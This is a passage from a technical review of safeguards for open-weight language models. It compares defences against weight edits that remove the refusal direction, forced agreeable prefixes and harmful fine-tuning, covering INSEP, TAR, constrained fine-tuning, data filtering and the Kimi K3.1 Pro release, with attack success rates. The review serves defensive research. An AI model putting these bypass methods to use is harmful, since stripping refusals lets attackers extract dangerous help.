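Here d₀ is the separability before training, and the w's are fixed weights. R, C and P are penalties, each the negative log-probability of a type of response. R is for the original model's own refusals of harmful requests, C is for its answers to harmless requests, and P is for refusals that follow an agreeable opening, as in a safety recovery example. The program draws a new opening each time from a pool of 86.

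The training also concentrates on the hardest cases. Each step starts with 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, selects the 64 of each kind that are easiest to tell apart, and makes those harder to tell apart.

On Llama-3.2-1B, the direction that an attacker would estimate and remove no longer separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. The AUC along it fell from 0.997 to 0.488, which is no better than guessing. A classifier free to use a different direction still reached 0.999. So the model can still distinguish the two kinds of prompt, but refusal no longer depends on the direction that the attacker removes. When the researchers removed the classifier's direction instead, harm stayed at 0.036, so a direction can separate the prompts very well without controlling refusal.

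### Results against edits and prefixes

The researchers compared seven defences, including their own, on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They tested each defence against four kinds of weight edit and against forced prefixes. The table gives average harm on a scale from 0 to 1. For each defence, the edits column shows the result for the kind of edit that did the most harm on average.

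| Defence | Forced prefixes | Most harmful edit | Composite score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.339 | 0.820 | 0.469 |
| *INSEP* | 0.036 | 0.113 | 0.799 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.161 | 0.571 | 0.563 |
| ART | 0.286 | 0.386 | 0.556 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.003 | 0.506 | 0.517 |
| Booster | 0.273 | 0.645 | 0.474 |
| ReFAT | 0.503 | 0.704 | 0.391 |
| AMRA (seven models) | 0.200 | 0.215 | 0.378 |

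ART, by Kuo and colleagues, abliterates the model during training and makes the edited version worse at producing harmful text. AMRA disguises the refusal signal, and Booster defends against harmful retraining.

The new method cut average harm under forced prefixes by about 90%. Only latent adversarial training cut it further, but it made some models refuse or give garbled answers to a large share of harmless requests. The training term for agreeable openings also works in other methods. Adding it to ReFAT on Qwen2.5-7B reduced harm under forced prefixes from 0.532 to 0.199, which is still above the undefended model's 0.101.

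The test openings were not in the training pool, but they were short phrases of agreement, some followed by the request rewritten as a title. The researchers did not test more elaborate openings or deep prefixes.

They did not combine an edit with a prefix either, and the combination can be much stronger than either attack alone. When Kuo and colleagues tested a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, a prefix succeeded on 37% of requests, an edit on 59%, and both together on 89%. On the 8-billion-parameter model, adding the prefix raised the edit's success rate only from 85% to 86%.

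The result for the smaller model directly addresses the objection. If a forced prefix still helps an attacker who has already edited the weights, resistance to prefixes may be useful even against that attacker. No one has tested whether that resistance would survive the edit.

### Why a low harm score can mislead

Because a harm classifier counts gibberish as safe, the researchers had a second model judge whether each reply was coherent and whether it was direct, meaning that it tried to answer the question. They combined the results into one score:

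(1 − harm) × min( coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal ) × min( 1, MMLU / original MMLU )

Taking the minimum prevents a defence from making up for incoherent replies with a low rate of over-refusal. On Gemma-2-2B, for example, AMRA reduced harm to 0.007, either under one of the attacks or on average across them, but only 17% of the model's replies addressed the question, so its composite score could not exceed 0.17.

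The researchers' own method shows the same problem when they remove the term that preserves harmless answers. On Qwen2.5-7B, removing it lowered harm under all five attacks, by 0.012 to 0.061, but also cut the share of coherent replies from 100% to 59%. Ranking by harm alone would therefore place this version above the full method.

The researchers who designed this score also designed the winning defence, and they ran the rival defences at default settings. Their results still show some weaknesses in their defence. The defended Phi-4 refused about 22% of harmless requests in over-refusal tests. On Mistral-7B, circuit breakers did slightly better than their defence when they counted only the most harmful attack. A more thorough search for the refusal direction raised the worst harm on the defended Llama-3.2-1B to 0.328, compared with 0.795 for the undefended model. The researchers did not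 test an attacker who designs the edit for the defended model.

They also left retraining out of the main tests. In one small check, they retrained Llama-3.2-1B on harmful examples for 100 steps. The defended model then scored 0.717 for harm and the undefended one 0.727. None of the other defences made much difference either, and four left the model slightly more harmful than no defence.

### Training against a simulated attacker

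Tamper-resistant training addresses retraining directly. In the best-known method, TAR, the developer repeatedly attacks the model during training and adjusts it so that the attack works less well. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, begin with a model that has ordinary refusal training. At each step, a program simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model on harmful data, then measures how harmful the result is. It uses that measurement to change the weights the attacker started from. Training minimises

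λ₁ × E[ L( attack(θ) ) ] + λ₂ × K(θ)

where θ stands for the model's weights and attack(θ) for the weights after the simulated attack. For refusals, L is the DPO loss, which is low when the attacked model still prefers a refusal to a harmful answer. K keeps the model's predictions and activations on ordinary text close to what they were.

Calculating exactly how a change in θ would affect attack(θ) requires tracing that change through every step of the attack, which takes a lot of computation. Tamirisa and colleagues instead treat the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. They calculate the correction for the attacked model and apply it to the original.

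The choice of L mattered a great deal. A version of the method for removing knowledge at first rewarded the model for making the attacker's training loss high. The model learned to disrupt only the attacker's first few training steps, and the attacker soon recovered. Ordinary refusal has a similar weakness, because it depends mainly on the first few tokens of a response. With a loss that rewarded uncertain predictions instead, the model eventually learned to hold the attacker back throughout the simulated attack.

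Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks and reported that its safeguards could withstand hundreds of training steps. They excluded jailbreaks from the attacks they considered.

A later method, SEAM, tries to make a model less capable if an attacker retrains it to comply with harmful requests. It trains the model so that the weight changes that improve harmful answers point in the opposite direction from those that improve ordinary answers.

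### How tamper-resistant models fared

Kuo and colleagues tested whether these methods also protect against attackers who do no retraining. The table gives success rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on BeaverTails.

| Training | Plain request | Forced prefix | Edit | Edit and prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
| SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% |
| TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% |

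SEAM gives little protection against an edit. TAR appeared to do much better in one experiment, but in a separate experiment with the same model and dataset, the edit succeeded against it 83% of the time. TAR also reduced the model's MMLU score from 68.0% to 47.4%, a large loss for a general-purpose model.

Hossain and colleagues found a similar drawback in the model that TAR's inventors released. Its worst harm score after tampering was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, but its accuracy on MMLU-Pro was about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Failure to follow the answer format explains 8 points of the drop, and wrong answers explain the rest. Accuracy this low might well deter attackers, but it would also deter most honest users.

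They also applied seven defences to three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using the settings from each defence's original paper. None withstood the full set of attacks:

- Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD left average harm within 0.04 of the undefended level on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.
- CTRL and T-Vaccine reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, roughly what guessing would achieve, yet average harm after malicious attacks was still at least 0.70.
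- TAR lowered average harm from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

Some of these defences were designed for weaker attackers, so Hossain and colleagues tried an attack with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. With tuned settings, Booster cut harm from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. Against the full-strength attack, harm was at least 0.82 whatever the settings.

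This suggests that tamper resistance might help a business that accidentally includes a few harmful examples when fine-tuning a model on its own data, though it would not stop someone who sets out to remove the refusals. But these tests measured only how the models handled plain harmful requests after tampering, so they do not show whether resistance to forced prefixes would also survive.

### Constrained fine-tuning

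Qi and colleagues proposed protecting refusals while the fine-tuning takes place. Their method lets training change most of a reply freely but resists changes to the first five tokens, where refusal training has most of its effect. For each training example, it minimises

−Σₜ (2/βₜ) × log σ( βₜ × log( P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / P₀(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ) )

where P₀ is the model before fine-tuning and σ is the same function as in DOOR. The constant βₜ sets how strongly the method resists change at position t. Qi and colleagues used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

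Suppose fine-tuning has already made a token ten times as likely as it was in the original model. If the token is third in the reply, the method reduces any further push in that direction to about 2% of its normal strength, compared with about 89% if the token is thirtieth. The model can therefore learn a new task while its opening words stay close to the original's.

Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 88.9% of requests after ordinary fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, but to only 4.6% when the fine-tuning was constrained. The constrained model still learned a harmless summarisation task almost as well, scoring 50.1 compared with 51.7 for the unconstrained model.

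But the protection comes from the training objective, and whoever runs the training chooses the objective. A company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers can impose the constraint on every job, but someone who has downloaded the weights can use ordinary fine-tuning instead. Hossain and colleagues make the same point about all defences that act during or after fine-tuning, so they concentrate on defences that a developer can build in before release.

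Even on a company's own servers, the constraint is poorly suited to defending against forced prefixes, because it preserves the model's tendency to open with a refusal, and a forced prefix replaces that opening. A company that offers fine-tuning would still need to reject partly written replies, or start from a model that can recover from them and check that it still can after fine-tuning.

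## Removing dangerous abilities before release

A forced prefix can make a model begin an answer it would otherwise refuse to give, but the rest of the answer still depends on what the model knows. If the developer has removed the dangerous knowledge, an attacker gains little by getting past the refusal. The strongest evidence for this approach comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which filtered texts on dangerous biology out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on the missing subject, over ten times more than models with defences added after training. But they could still use the missing facts when given them in the prompt, and filtering does not seem to prevent harms that need no special knowledge.

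### Filtering and unlearning

A developer teaches a model to predict text by minimising

Σₜ mₜ × ( −log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) )

over all the training text, where mₜ is a weight that is normally 1. Filtering sets the weight to 0 for dangerous text before training starts, usually by deleting whole documents, so the model never learns to predict that text. Unlearning starts from a finished model that has already learned it. In the simplest method, gradient ascent, the developer makes the weight negative for dangerous text and keeps it at 1 for ordinary text, so further training makes the dangerous text less likely. Circuit breakers can also serve as an unlearning method if the developer trains them on scientific texts instead of harmful answers.

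Unlearning has proved easy to reverse. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, and later training seems to hide that knowledge more than erase it. Rathi and Radford (2026) report in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that current unlearning methods fail after a few steps of hostile fine-tuning. Harmless fine-tuning can also remove protections. When O'Brien and colleagues retrained their circuit-breaker models on ordinary Wikipedia text, the protection quickly disappeared, but the filtered models did not regain the missing knowledge.

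The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls filtering uniquely durable because a user cannot reactivate an ability the model never learned. But a user can still teach the model that ability, so the value of filtering depends on how much training that takes.

### The Deep Ignorance experiment

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons, but used the subject matter of WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test, as a fairly harmless substitute. Experts wrote the test's questions, which cover topics such as virology and the genetic engineering of viruses.

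The filter has two stages. For the first, a language model compiled a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, and a program flagged any document in the training data that contained at least two of them. In the second, a small classifier could select which flagged documents to remove, which took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in pretraining and 9% in a shorter final stage of training.

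The researchers trained the models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, so to measure knowledge more accurately, they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. Circuit breakers did slightly better than filtering on the ordinary multiple-choice version. Filtering caused no noticeable decline in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

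The main test was an attack that fine-tuned the model on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject. It took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, which many organisations could afford. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not very much, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain than computing power, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. That seems plausible for weapons knowledge, but only one attacker has to pay for the data if he then publishes the retrained model, as people already do with abliterated models.

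The researchers did not test forced prefixes, but their models had no refusal training for a prefix to bypass, so the low scores must come from missing knowledge. A forced prefix that merely agrees to help should therefore gain an attacker very little on this subject. A fair test of a filtered model has to check whether its answers are correct, because the model might still write a confident answer full of errors, and a guard model that doesn't check facts could count it as a successful attack.

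### Facts supplied in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtered models could use dangerous information they had never learned. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

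A deep prefix can supply missing knowledge in the same way, but only knowledge that the attacker already has. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar point about search tools. If a model can find the information online, so can the person using it, so the model probably adds little. This is less reassuring when the information is scattered across hundreds of technical papers, because a novice may need the model to find, combine and explain it.

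### Later tests

Researchers have since extended the method, though not to language models as large as those companies now release. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. Radford had found years earlier that GPT-2, trained on English web pages, learned some French from short quotations in those pages. A document filter would either miss such passages or discard whole pages to remove them. Rathi and Radford's filter gives unwanted tokens a weight of 0, and in one version also replaces them with a placeholder so that the model never sees them.

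Researchers used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the rest of biology. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored at about chance on two sets of medical exam questions. An unfiltered model could predict medical text equally well with about one 7,000th of the training computation. To match a model trained with document filtering, it needed about one 30th. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models.

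The factor of 7,000 measures how badly the model learned medicine during pretraining and doesn't show how much work an attacker would need to teach the model medicine afterwards. Token filtering had a much smaller advantage against hostile fine-tuning, where it was about ten times as robust as a leading unlearning method. The trend with size is encouraging, but Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is more than 1,500 times larger than the largest model in the study.

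*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found a similar trend in models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at tasks involving those proteins, and performance generally fell more in larger models. This matters because developers typically release specialised biology models with open weights.

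Gradient ascent may also work better during pretraining than after it. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) alternated it with ordinary training on filtered data. To make a one-billion-parameter model trained this way match an unfiltered model's predictions, an attacker needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text as with filtering alone. Teaching the model falsehoods has been less successful. O'Brien and colleagues added deliberately false biology documents to the training data and found no convincing improvement over filtering. The documents often raised the models' scores on the dangerous subject.

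### Moonshot's attempt with Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI tried a version of this approach on a leading open-weight model in October 2026. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company noticed the model getting better at exploiting software flaws during training. It traced the improvement to security material in the mid-training data (mid-training is a stage between pretraining and the final training) and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

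Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. In the company's in-house test, the model receives a program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and must exploit a recently disclosed flaw. It has three attempts at each task and succeeds if it can run code of its own choosing on the target. In *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Constantin (2026) also reports the company's scores for two other models.

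| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, security data kept | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |

The removal lowered the score by 9.5 percentage points, but the drop is hard to interpret. All four scores match a test with 21 tasks, with 19, 17, 18 and 7 of them solved. If the test was that small, the model solved only two fewer tasks after the removal, which could easily be chance. A test with 42 or 63 tasks could produce the same percentages and would make the drop somewhat more convincing. The test is internal, so outsiders can't repeat it or judge whether its tasks are representative.

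The version trained with security data solved 57.2 percentage points more tasks than K3, and even at face value, removing that data reversed only about a sixth of the gain. Most of the new ability seems to have come from training that Moonshot kept. The test may understate the effect of the removal, since a model that solves 90.5% of tasks is close to the maximum score and allowing three attempts can hide a loss of reliability. If attempts were independent, the success rate on a single attempt would be about 54% with the security data and 43% without it, so the model would still be very capable after the removal.

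The removal also came later in training than in the Deep Ignorance experiment. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, and Maier mentions no filtering of the original pretraining data. The model may therefore retain much of the security knowledge that K3 learned from that data, and the removal may be less durable than the one O'Brien and colleagues tested. The published comparison doesn't show how quickly fine-tuning would restore the missing ability.

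An independent test would be more informative. British and American government institutes ran one on K3, and NIST, the US standards agency, reports that K3 was well behind the best American models at developing exploits. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* reports that forced prefixes also defeat K3.1 Pro's refusals. An attacker can therefore use whatever hacking ability the model still has.

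### The decision to release

Moonshot put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Until then, the company could have retrained the model, delayed it or offered it only as a hosted service. It cannot recall the copies already downloaded. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes a warning from the UK AI Security Institute that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The decision to release is the developer's last point of control, so the developer should make it assuming that some users will remove every safeguard.

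OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models on that assumption before releasing them in August 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them using reinforcement learning, with access to web browsing. For hacking, they trained it as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system.

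The retrained model did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" capability level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

This kind of test suits open-weight models because it measures what the model can do after someone has trained it for harm, so the conclusion doesn't depend on refusals. Giving the model web access also tests the main weakness of filtering, which is that the model can look up facts it never learned. In the Deep Ignorance experiment, fine-tuning combined with supplied information was the only attack that defeated every defence.

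The test still gives only a lower bound on the worst case, because an attacker may later have better data or methods than the developer's own team. The comparison with existing open models is also a weak standard if every developer uses it, because a series of releases that each add a little to what is already available could together add a great deal.

Moonshot used a different standard. AsiaOne reports that the company aims not to release weights that would push hacking ability beyond that of any existing model. According to Maier, it considers K3.1 Pro weaker than closed models that have been public for at least three months. But an attacker might well prefer a slightly weaker open model that nobody monitors, so being weaker than the best closed models doesn't show that a release is safe.

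Governments may also make part of this decision for developers. In October 2026, China proposed banning the export of technology for generating malware with AI and restricting the export of AI tools that help find software flaws, according to AsiaOne.

### What removal costs and what it leaves

Removing dangerous knowledge from a model also takes it away from people who would use it well. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit, so a model that is worse at attacking software will probably be worse at securing it too. Likewise, a biology model with little knowledge of viral proteins is less useful for designing vaccines.

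Filters also remove a lot of harmless text. In the final stage of O'Brien and colleagues' training, the strict filter removed 9.36% of documents and the version with the classifier removed 4.96%, so the classifier cleared nearly half of the documents that the keyword search flagged. Filtering by token removes less harmless text. In Rathi and Radford's tests, it reduced medical ability as much as document filtering did, but harmed biology ability less.

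Better filters will not help when a dangerous ability develops from useful ones. K3.1 Pro kept most of its exploit ability without the security data, probably because exploiting a program depends heavily on understanding code, which Moonshot wanted the model to keep doing well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adds that researchers do not yet know which training texts produce which abilities.

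Honest users can recover some of what filtering removes. A virologist can give a filtered model the papers she is working from, just as an attacker can. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running a closed model could give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive material. The developer of an open-weight model can restrict such a database too, but cannot stop other people from building their own.

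Many of the harms that refusal training covers need no rare knowledge, since nearly any capable model can write a threatening letter, a racist pamphlet or a fraudulent email. Filtering toxic text out of the training data has not reliably prevented this kind of misuse. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered for harmful content, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. The researchers suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, which a filter can remove, and that a willingness to insult people or comply with harmful requests can emerge without such documents.

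For these harms, developers still need models that refuse even after a forced prefix. Filtering does not seem to make such refusals harder to train, at least where the filter removes specialised knowledge. Rathi and Radford found that models with token filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did, even though knowing less about medicine might have made it harder for them to recognise which requests to refuse.
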